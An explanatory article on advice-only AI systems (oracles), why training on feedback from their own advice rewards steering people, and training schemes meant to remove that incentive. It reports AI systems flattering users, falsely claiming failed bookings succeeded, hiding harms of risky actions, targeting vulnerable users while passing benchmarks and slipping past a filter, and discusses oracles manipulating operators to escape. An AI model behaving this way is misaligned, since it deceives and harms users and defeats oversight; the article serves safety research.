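# Advice-only AI without real-world feedback: training costs, simulation and incentives

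## What an advice-only system is, and what it may learn from

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. People may ask it what will happen or what they should do, and they are free to ignore the answer. Researchers have long hoped that an oracle would be safer than a system that acts, because it has fewer ways to do harm. Some would also keep it from learning what happened after people took its advice, because they worry that a system that learns which answers work may learn to steer the people who read them. Without those results, the system has to learn from something else, such as old records, forecasts that can be checked later without anyone acting on them, or simulations of the people it advises. These substitutes cost money, and a company that finds them too expensive can build a system that acts instead.

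### Oracles, tools and agents

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, first suggested the name "Oracle AI", according to the *Oracle AI* entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong. The usual definition comes from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*: an Oracle AI "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They had in mind a machine more intelligent than humans, and they thought it might be dangerous even in this limited form. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Someone asks for a cure for cancer, and the oracle returns a DNA sequence that it says will produce a protein that cures the disease, but nobody can check that the protein will fold as predicted.

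"Holden" in that title is Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Earlier that year, his *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* had argued that the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, seemed to neglect the difference between an agent and a safer kind of system, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on such things as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore the result, and the program has no goal that depends on the choice.

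Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including the action's likely results and the other actions that scored well. The agent instead carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, and the corresponding agent would be a car that drives itself to the airport.

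Karnofsky also distinguished tools from oracles. The oracles he had read about were either agents with their own aims, confined to a box, or machines whose makers had given them a desire to be helpful. A tool, on his account, has no desires. This difference is internal to the system. Both kinds only give answers, so both are oracles in the broad sense, which covers any system whose only outputs are answers, forecasts or advice.

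Yudkowsky doubted that the inside could be so simple. "Show the user the best plan" is an English sentence, and a programmer still has to specify what makes one answer better than another. Accuracy is the obvious criterion, but it is hard to specify, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered various ways of measuring it. Suppose the program picks whichever explanation brings the user's beliefs closest to reality. An answer can raise that score by changing either the beliefs or reality. Yudkowsky borrows a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that he will certainly die soon. In despair he kills himself, which makes the forecast true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

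### Limits on outputs and limits on learning

Karnofsky's definition of a tool combines two restrictions that people often treat as one. The tool may not act, and it must take its data set D as fixed, so it can suggest collecting more data but cannot collect it. These restrictions don't specify what D contains. If the makers added the results of the tool's advice to D every year, it would still be a tool by his definition, but it would be learning from its effects on its users.

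One rule limits the system's outputs, so that it may talk but not act. Another limits training on advice feedback, which means any training signal taken from what happened after the system gave its own advice, including users' ratings of that advice. A system can obey either rule and break the other.

A plain chatbot only produces text, but its developers may still train it on the effects of that text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in ChatGPT's reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal rates them, and the developers adjust the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI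 began to withdraw it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together caused this behavior, and that user ratings had probably amplified it.

User reactions also influenced that episode by a second route. Before the launch, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the users liked it, and OpenAI released it. Even if no ratings had been used in training, the users' approval would still have helped decide which version was kept. A strict ban on advice feedback therefore has to cover the developers' choice between versions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) includes that choice in the ban for its proposed Scientist AI.

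The opposite case is a system that acts but has learned nothing from its own actions. Silver and Sutton (2025) note in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that language models first learned to call other programs largely from human examples of tool use. Such a model acts in the world, but its training data consist of other people's actions. A pure predictor can end up in the same position if someone places it inside a scaffold, ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and can turn its answers into actions. Bengio and colleagues accept this, since they want to keep the training free of consequences and leave any acting to the code around the predictor.

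### The treatment adviser

Suppose a group of hospitals wants a system that advises doctors which of two treatments, A or B, to give for an illness. The system reads a patient's record, recommends a treatment, and estimates the chance of recovery under each. It obeys both limits on an advice-only system because it cannot prescribe anything, and its makers never train it on what happened to patients whose doctors had read its advice or on whether those doctors found the advice useful.

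The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose A or B from a patient's record. Its horizon is the number of successive steps over which its advice is meant to work. If the patient needs only one course of treatment, the horizon is one step. If the doctor sees the patient monthly for two years and chooses between A and B each time, the horizon is 24 steps, and there are 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible sequences of treatments. No hospital has records of them all, so the makers might build a simulator, a program that stands in for the world or for people. Here it would produce artificial patients who respond to A and B, and perhaps artificial doctors who follow the advice or don't. The simulator's fidelity is how closely those responses match the real ones.

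The doctors complicate the question that the system has to answer. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong discussion of the tool proposal, one commenter asked what a tool's prediction function is supposed to predict. It might predict what follows if people carry out an action, or what follows if the computer outputs that action as its answer. In a hospital the two can differ a good deal. Take some invented numbers: 60 patients in 100 recover on A and 70 on B, doctors give A by habit, and they follow a recommendation of B in half of all cases, whoever the patient is. Giving everyone B yields 70 recoveries in 100. Recommending B to everyone yields 65. If doctors follow the advice in a share ε of cases, the general formula is

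recoveries per 100 = (1 − ε) × 60 + ε × 70.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models advice as a mixture of the same form, but in his model the adviser's own messages can raise ε. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later he follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. A treatment adviser could have the same effect on doctors. To forecast the results of its advice, it would need to know about both the treatments and the people who read its recommendations.

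### Three sources of learning about the world

Passive outcomes are those recorded whether or not the system gave any advice. The treatment adviser can learn from patients treated before its introduction, hospitals that do not use it, and published trials. A weather forecaster can learn from whether it rained the next day. A ban on advice feedback still lets a system learn from passive outcomes, but its advice can start to influence them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that once somebody reads an oracle's output and acts on it, the output becomes a cause of the events it describes. A hospital's recovery figures are passive until its doctors start to read the adviser's recommendations, after which the figures are partly a result of the advice. As more hospitals adopt the system, there is less evidence about current practice that its advice has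 not affected.

Advice feedback is the source that the ban excludes. For the treatment adviser, it would include how patients recovered after their doctors saw a recommendation, and what the doctors thought of it. Silver and Sutton call an expert's rating of health advice a prejudgement if nobody has tried the advice yet. They contrast this with measures of consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate or a report of how bad a headache is after medication. They argue that a system that learns only from prejudgements cannot discover strategies that the raters undervalue.

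A ban on advice feedback excludes the heart rates and the headaches. It is less clear whether it should also exclude the expert's prejudgement, which is made before any patient has followed the advice. Bengio and colleagues would exclude it too, because they think training on human ratings rewards outputs for their effect on the rater, which already creates pressure to steer. Neither version of the ban covers what the system learns within a conversation. A doctor may type that last week's patient did badly on B, and the system may adjust its next answer without being retrained. Silver and Sutton count this kind of adaptation as learning. To prevent it, the makers would need a separate rule about what the system may read.

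The remaining source is the system's own actions. A coding agent runs a program and observes whether it works. A treatment agent would give the drug and record the result. By definition, an oracle cannot learn this way in the world, though it may be able to in a simulator. AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs and, according to Silver and Sutton, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. No human user had to follow any advice. Mathematics is unusual, however, because a program can check a proof, whereas no program can determine as reliably whether a patient would have recovered.

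### The argument in six premises

The argument that withholding feedback makes advice-only systems expensive, and so pushes developers toward agents, combines ideas from people with different and sometimes opposite aims. Silver and Sutton want systems to learn far more from consequences, while Bengio and colleagues want to build a predictor that never learns from them.

1. **Advice feedback rewards steering.** A system that learns from what people do with its advice can earn more by influencing them. Oberman proves this for a model adviser that earns a reward from each round's approval: past a certain degree of patience, its best policy is to cultivate reliance.

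2. **Withholding the feedback removes that reward.** Bengio and colleagues hold this view. Training that never uses the consequences of deployment has, they argue, no direct reason to search for the rare predictors that would cause harm.

3. **Records alone do not show what advice would do.** The old hospital files show what happened when doctors chose for reasons of their own, without having read the adviser. Silver and Sutton make the broader claim that a system without grounding in the real world becomes an echo chamber of existing human knowledge. Karnofsky, though he favored tools, remarked that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". He was objecting to the launch of an all-powerful agent on the strength of theory alone, but the remark applies to a two-year treatment plan as well.

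4. **Simulation must fill the gap, and the fidelity it needs grows with the horizon.** Small errors at each step can add up. A standard bound that Oberman uses for a related purpose gives an idea of the rate: if two processes differ slightly at every step, the worst-case difference in their total value grows with the square of the effective horizon. Ten times as many steps can mean a hundred times the error. Silver and Sutton add that earlier systems, which mastered games in simulators, never made the leap to open-ended problems in reality.

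5. **This costs more than learning from use.** A deployed system that may learn from its effects finds signals all around it, and Silver and Sutton list dozens, from exam results to profits. The makers of a system that may not do so have to build or buy a substitute.

6. **Developers therefore prefer agents, unless something offsets the cost.** The essayist Gwern Branwen is the best-known defender of this conclusion, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

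The premises depend on one another. If advice feedback does not reward steering, there is little reason to withhold that feedback, and the extra costs never arise. If records are enough for some kinds of advice, those kinds need no simulator.

The step to agents is weaker than the others. The extra costs come from withholding feedback, and a developer could avoid them by collecting feedback while still selling a system that only talks, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2025. Cost would favor agents in particular only if acting had some advantage of its own. Yudkowsky suggests one when he observes that most software already acts without asking, because a person's advice usually costs too much or adds too little. A car applies stability control without first suggesting it to the driver, and a high-frequency trading program could not wait for someone to approve each order.

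## Why feedback on its own advice rewards a system for steering people

Premise 1, that feedback on advice rewards steering, only requires the reward to depend on something the advice can change. Nobody has to give the system a wish to influence people.

### From answer to score

Suppose the makers of the treatment adviser drop the ban on advice feedback and reward the system whenever a patient recovers. The adviser recommends treatment B, a doctor prescribes it, and the patient recovers. Training then makes the system more likely to recommend B for similar patients. After enough patients, the system will have learned that B works better than A, which is the reason to want the feedback.

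The reward also rises if more doctors comply. In the earlier example, recommending B to everyone led to 65 recoveries in 100, because doctors followed the advice only half the time. If more alarming wording persuaded nine doctors in ten, there would be 69. Training on recoveries would favor the alarming wording even if the alarm was false. Patients happen to gain in this case. They would lose if the makers used doctors' ratings as the reward and doctors who prescribe A by habit rated an adviser higher for agreeing with them. The adviser would then learn to recommend A, and recoveries would fall to 60, the figure for A alone.

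*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to find such incentives from a diagram of the problem. In a causal influence diagram, a rectangle stands for the system's decision, an octagon for its reward, and circles for the other things that matter. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Changing something from outside can affect what lies downstream of it, but not what lies upstream. Arrows into the decision show what the system knows when it decides.

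Their diagram of a question-answering system contains the query, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so arrows run from the query, the answer and the world to the reward. People read the answer and act on it, so another arrow runs from the answer to the world.

A system has an *intervention incentive* on some part of the diagram if it could get a higher expected reward by controlling that part as well as its own decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward, after removing any arrows that carry useless information to the decision. Such a chain leads from the state of the world to the reward. A weather forecaster would score better if it could control the rain, but this incentive is harmless because no arrow runs from its forecast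 to the rain. For the question-answering system, an arrow does run from its answer to the state of the world, so it has both an incentive to influence the world and a means of doing so. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week, which causes investors to lose confidence and the company to fail.

The theorem shows only that the incentive exists for some set of probabilities. Its strength and direction depend on how people react, so working them out requires numbers for those reactions.

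### A bank run that depends on its forecast

A forecaster announces a probability p that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Customers read the announcement, and it makes the true probability of a run

q = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The chance of a run is 10% if the forecaster announces 0 and 90% if it announces 1. Its makers score it by squared error, so when it announces p, its loss is (1 − p)² if the run happens and p² if it doesn't.

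Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. The guarantee has a condition. As *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event, an assumption that McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. The bank's customers violate it. The expected loss is

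q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²,

and it has two components. One is the squared gap between the announced and the true probability. The other is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probability.

| Announced p | True q | Loss from misreporting, (p − q)² | Loss from uncertainty, q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
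| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The only forecast that matches the probability it produces is 0.5, and it has the highest loss. A forecast of 0 or 1 misstates the chance of a run by ten percentage points, which adds 0.01 to the loss, but it also makes the bank's future easier to predict, which lowers the loss by 0.16. Training to minimize the loss will therefore push the forecaster to one of these extremes, and its forecast will change the chance of a run. Both extremes have the same loss, although one leaves the bank probably safe and the other leaves it probably ruined.

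*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions of this kind performative. Its example is a bank that considers a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A predictor is *performatively stable* if no other predictor would do better on the outcomes that its own use produces, as with the forecast of 0.5 here. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when every predictor is scored on the outcomes that its own use would produce, as with the forecasts of 0 and 1.

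Perdomo and colleagues show that under certain smoothness conditions the stable forecast is close to the one with the lowest expected loss, so a weak influence need not distort forecasts much. They use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, a forecast of p makes the chance of heads 0.6 + 0.2p. The stable forecast, which matches the chance it produces, is 75%. The forecaster minimizes expected loss by announcing 83%, which raises the true chance to about 77%. This overstates the chance of heads, but it is still well short of announcing 100%.

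Choosing a different strictly proper scoring rule does not always solve this problem. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every such rule there are cases in which the only self-consistent forecast fails to get the best score, even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. They also simulate a family of cases that includes the linear bank run above. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts had an average error of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced probabilities and the true ones.

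With only two outcomes, a designer who knows the maximum strength of the influence can make the error as small as desired. This requires errors at some probabilities to count exponentially more than errors at others, so a model might learn to predict accurately near two-thirds but not near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had also found that proper rules can reward manipulation in a two-outcome model, and identified a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in that model.

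Advice about several options creates another opportunity to steer people, because they usually take only one option. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells an example by Othman and Sandholm that fits the hospital well. Suppose that 50% of patients recover on treatment A and 25% on treatment B. The adviser states both chances, the doctor picks the treatment with the higher one, and the makers score only the forecast for that treatment. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to what happened. An honest adviser gets the doctor to choose A and has an expected score of −0.69. If it claims that only 20% recover on A, the doctor chooses B, and the expected score improves to −0.56.

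Half as many patients recover, and nobody discovers that the claim about A is false, because no patient receives A. B gets the better score only because its bad results are easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when one adviser informs someone who always picks the best-looking option.

### What happens when users' ratings are the reward

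A chatbot that learns from users' ratings gains by making users approve, much as the forecaster in these models gains by making events predictable. One example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The company finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. On Sunday it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

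In the longer account, OpenAI added that the update had probably weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The model did well on OpenAI's standard behavior tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy.

This is weak evidence about ratings alone, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and neither account isolates the effect of the ratings. OpenAI's first remedy was to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is still feedback on advice, measured later. A later rating might record a user's regret at having followed the advice, but it might also reward the kind of reliance that Oberman's model predicts.

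In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) could study ratings more directly because they ran the training themselves. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training. It answered simulated users, and another language model supplied the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained it to make approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and repeated the process with each new version until the ratings stopped rising. They generated 128,000 opening situations covering therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

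Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In the booking conversations, the booking software always failed, but the user couldn't see that. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?").

The conversations about risky actions include every step from the model's answer to the user's rating. A simulated user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decided, and the experience affected the later ratings. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, because their simulated users had a good time whenever they chose the harmful action.

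They also tested a version of the therapy conversations in which only 2% of users, rather than all of them, would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it treated the rest properly. It scored no worse than the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on such averages would have had no warning.

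Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, which did little. They mixed safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful behavior remained. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model learned instead to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

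The experiment's main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers wrote the vulnerable users to be gullible or overdependent, though they report that the targeting persists even when the model isn't told this. Larger models, up to Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that longer horizons make steering worse.

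In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 leading models with human respondents and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when the queries involved deception or illegality. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one case in which someone asked whether it was acceptable to hang trash on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit said that visitors to such a park should take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

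Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. A single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else. Yet in their 2025 preprint, they report that the flattery also increased users' trust, which creates an incentive to provide more of it.

These experiments measured how finished models affect people, so they can't establish that ratings made the models sycophantic. Williams and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was unclear how much sycophancy came from reinforcement learning and how much from the text that models learn from. Cheng and colleagues do fill the largest gap in the simulated experiment by showing that advice changed real people's intentions. People also put more trust in the advice that changed their intentions for the worse, which is the kind of reaction that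 a rating system would reward.

### Whether accuracy alone creates the incentive

A good objection to premise 1 in its broad form is that a model trained once, on a fixed dataset, cannot gain anything by influencing the world. If the bank forecaster learns from records of past banks, every version of it is trained on the same records, which no announcement can change. Its answers therefore do not affect the world during training. Bengio and colleagues rely on this when they propose to train their predictor only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions.

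Oesterheld and colleagues go further, arguing that even a forecaster that learns from events it has influenced may get no reward for influencing them. Ordinary training by gradient descent treats each outcome as fixed and moves the forecast a little toward it. If the forecaster announces 0.8, the chance of a run is 0.74, so on average training moves the forecast down. If it announces 0.2, the chance is 0.26, so training moves the forecast up. The forecast settles at 0.5, even though 0.5 has the highest expected loss, because training never compares the loss at one forecast with the loss at another.

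Training by trial and error does make that comparison. The expected loss is 0.196 at 0.8 and 0.154 at 0.9, so the method favors 0.9, and the same comparison then moves the answer toward 1. Oesterheld and colleagues identify two common families of reinforcement learning that work this way, policy gradients and Q-learning. A search over training settings would have the same effect if it kept the settings that led to the best total score. The incentive arises only if the score depends on what the answer causes and training chooses between answers by comparing those scores, so the goal of accuracy does not create it alone.

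Even when a system has no incentive to steer people, its forecasts can change what happens. Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example has three self-consistent forecasts, at 10%, 60% and 90%. With repeated retraining, a forecast that starts slightly above 60% rises to 90%, and one that starts slightly below 60% falls to 10%. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an experiment that tested a method of hiding some answers from readers. In it, a company whose profit forecast is published earns 70% of the profit it would have made anyway plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course to earn 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6, and the only forecast that comes true is 10.5.

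Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence them, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Removing the reward for steering does not solve this problem, but it does remove the pressure to look for answers that have a larger effect.

Hudson doubts that even this much is safe, and lists ways steering could arise without anyone training through a forecast's effects. A model might search internally among possible answers and pick the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might keep optimizing its score in a setting where it can influence the outcome. Hudson presents these as possibilities, and they matter mainly for systems that plan much better than a simple forecaster. Hudson also mentions that models could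 be selected by means other than gradient descent, including economic competition. That concern applies regardless of what happens inside the model, and companies already select between models.

### Which current practices contain the loop

Tuning a model on users' ratings gives it an incentive to steer those users. OpenAI, like Williams and colleagues, used ratings to make whatever had earned approval more likely. Training a system only to predict a thumbs-up would not reward it for earning one. Each round of training on approval uses a fixed batch of conversations, but this makes little difference because the ratings already record how users reacted. Ratings by paid annotators create a weaker form of the same incentive. Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about the individual annotator, so it can learn only what works on average, whereas a user's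 own messages help it tailor the answer.

Repeated retraining on usage data sometimes contains the loop. If a company retrains a forecaster on what happened, using ordinary gradient descent, the result is mostly the drift toward a self-consistent forecast. If the company instead trains a chatbot to produce more of the conversations that users liked or continued, it rewards the chatbot for influencing users. Williams and colleagues cite published accounts of chatbots that learn from deployment in this way, and note that recommender systems, which choose what people see next on a website or app, normally do too.

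Live tests can reintroduce feedback from a system's own advice even if every version was trained on fixed data. Suppose a company tests two bank forecasters, one that always announces a 0.5 probability of a run and one that always announces 1. The second has a lower average loss, 0.10 against 0.25, so the company keeps it, and nine in ten banks suffer a run instead of five in ten. A single launch decision, like the one on the GPT-4o update, selects only weakly, but the effect can build up over repeated launches, and by May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to that model in about a year. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over concerns about behavior even when live tests look good.

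## Training methods that remove the reward for steering, and the price of each

According to Premise 2, a system without feedback on its own advice gets no reward for steering people. Researchers have proposed several training methods to remove that reward, but not all of them withhold the feedback. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that nobody read, and the Scientist AI is not scored on the effects of its answers. A low-bandwidth oracle and a pair of competing predictors are scored on what happens after people read their answers, and their designers rely on short answers and competition, respectively, to prevent steering. If either method were enough, developers would not need a substitute for feedback.

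### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their oracles for a pessimistic case. They assume the system is arbitrarily intelligent, pursues the highest reward it can get, and could produce at least one output that would lead people to release it from confinement.

With their counterfactual oracle, people ask about some quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle gives an answer, o, and chance decides whether anyone will see it. Usually people do see it, but only after the operators have shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs. An automatic system then hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The reward is

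R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle does best by reporting the value of F that it expects if nobody reads the answer. F cannot depend on an answer that nobody read, so the usual guarantee for proper scoring rules, which failed for the bank forecaster, holds again. A manipulative answer could affect people only if they read it, and in that case the reward is zero whatever they do. All this requires that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic system.

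The scored events are passive outcomes because the oracle did not influence them. But each scored answer is one that nobody could read, so 10,000 scored answers leave 10,000 questions unanswered at any erasure rate. Getting that many scores takes 1,000,000 questions if erasures occur in 1% of cases, and 100,000 if they occur in 10%. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions in one session, which makes erasures less frequent without reducing the number of lost answers. Each score also has to wait for its outcome, so a two-year treatment plan would produce no score for two years. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes similarly object that the training can be slow and expensive, and that it gives up some opportunities to learn.

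The answers also describe a world in which nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke show this effect in their experiment with 26 fictional companies, whose profits range from 0 to 25 if no forecast appears. They trained a small neural network only on erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published forecasts. Under the profit rule described earlier, a company that would have earned 25 earns 32.5 once investors read a forecast of 25. More training cannot close that gap, because the network is rewarded for predicting profits when nobody reads the forecast, and 25 is the correct prediction for that case.

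This matters a great deal for advice, though hardly at all for a rain forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. In the hospital example, doctors who haven't read a recommendation give A by habit, so the erased cases would mostly show how patients do on A. To learn about B, the hospital would have to give B to some of those patients without consulting the adviser, which amounts to a clinical trial. Even then, the adviser could not learn how many doctors follow a recommendation, because no doctor sees one in the scored cases.

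Information can also leak out of the erased cases. Users still want an answer after an erasure, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that they must not put the question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would be so disciplined and expect them to reword the question and ask again. The scores would then come from a world influenced by the oracle's answers on the topic.

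Rubi and Johannes raise a related problem that one company cannot solve by being careful with its own oracle. Suppose that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer, but it expects people to read the other's. In the company example, the company would earn 6 without any forecast. Suppose investors react in the same way to either oracle. If one oracle predicts 6, the other should predict 7.8, the first should then predict 8.88, and so on. They agree only at 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast. The oracles can therefore arrive together at the forecast that erasure was supposed to prevent, even though neither is rewarded for influencing anyone.

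An oracle could avoid this by describing a world where nobody can build oracles. Rubi and Johannes point out that nobody knows how to train an oracle to do that, since no real question ever resolves in such a world, and that its predictions might be of little use in ours.

### Restricting the adviser to a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle may only choose from a list of answers that its operators believe to be safe. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, the operators would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. People read the answer and act on it, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens. This is advice feedback, so the oracle is still rewarded for steering, and the list only limits how much steering it can do.

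Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which of N companies will have the best-performing stock next week. If the chosen company ranks r-th, the reward is (N − r)/(N − 1), so the best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination.

A short list prevents long persuasive messages, which were their main concern. It doesn't prevent ordinary steering, because one word can be enough to steer someone. In the earlier bank example, a forecaster that can only say "yes" or "no" is right nine times in ten with either answer, and one of those answers probably ruins the bank. A treatment adviser that can only say "A" or "B" can still learn to say "A" because the doctors who rate it prefer A.

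Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to choose the questions carefully. Good questions have answers that don't depend on whether people know them. A question is also acceptable if it is "top answer preserving", which means that the best answer when the oracle says nothing is still the best when it speaks. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely event likely just by naming it. To tell these kinds of question apart, the operators would have to know how people react to the advice, which they may not know without experience of giving it.

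The limit on length makes complex advice much harder to give. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to five bits, enough to pick one of 32 answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs a ten-bit message. The operators could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half, but only if they can check and reward the first half before they start the second oracle. Otherwise, the two oracles might produce halves that are each safe alone but dangerous together. For a treatment adviser that chooses between A and B each month, five bits cover a five-month plan, while a two-year plan needs 24 bits. The adviser also has no room to explain its choice to the doctor.

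The low-bandwidth oracle can answer some questions that the counterfactual oracle cannot, because people can judge the results themselves. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking it which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. A funder would pay for the recommended project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Every scored answer therefore requires funding a second project. They allow the comparison to be entirely subjective, which rewards the oracle for picking whatever the judge will like.

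### Making two predictors compete

Hudson keeps the feedback but changes how the adviser is scored. In the earlier example, half of patients recover on A and a quarter on B, but under the original scoring the adviser does better if it claims that only 20% recover on A and the doctor then chooses B.

Hudson's remedy uses at least two predictors and scores them against each other. Each predictor forecasts the result of every option, and the decision-maker picks one. Each predictor then receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the final scores always add up to zero. In the main version, an optimistic decision-maker believes the most favorable forecast for each option, then picks the option that looks best. The numbers below are for two predictors and the logarithmic score from the earlier example.

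| Forecasts | Treatment chosen | First predictor's accuracy score | Second predictor's accuracy score | First predictor's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | A | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Both claim 20% for A | B | −0.56 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Only the second claims 20% for A | A | −0.69 | −0.92 | +0.22 |
| Both claim 60% for B | B | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 |
| Only the second claims 60% for B | B | −0.56 | −0.81 | +0.25 |

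If both predictors understate A, the doctor chooses the more predictable treatment, but neither predictor gains because both accuracy scores improve equally. Either one can then gain by predicting A accurately, because the optimistic doctor will believe it and choose A, and the other predictor will lose points for its false prediction. If both predictors exaggerate B, either one can predict B accurately without changing the doctor's choice, and it will score higher than the other.

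Hudson proves that this holds in general. In an equilibrium, no predictor can gain by changing its own forecast. Honest forecasts by everyone are always an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker picks the option she would prefer if she knew the truth, and all predictors are honest about that option. They don't gain by lying about the other options, but they have only a weak incentive to be accurate about them. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

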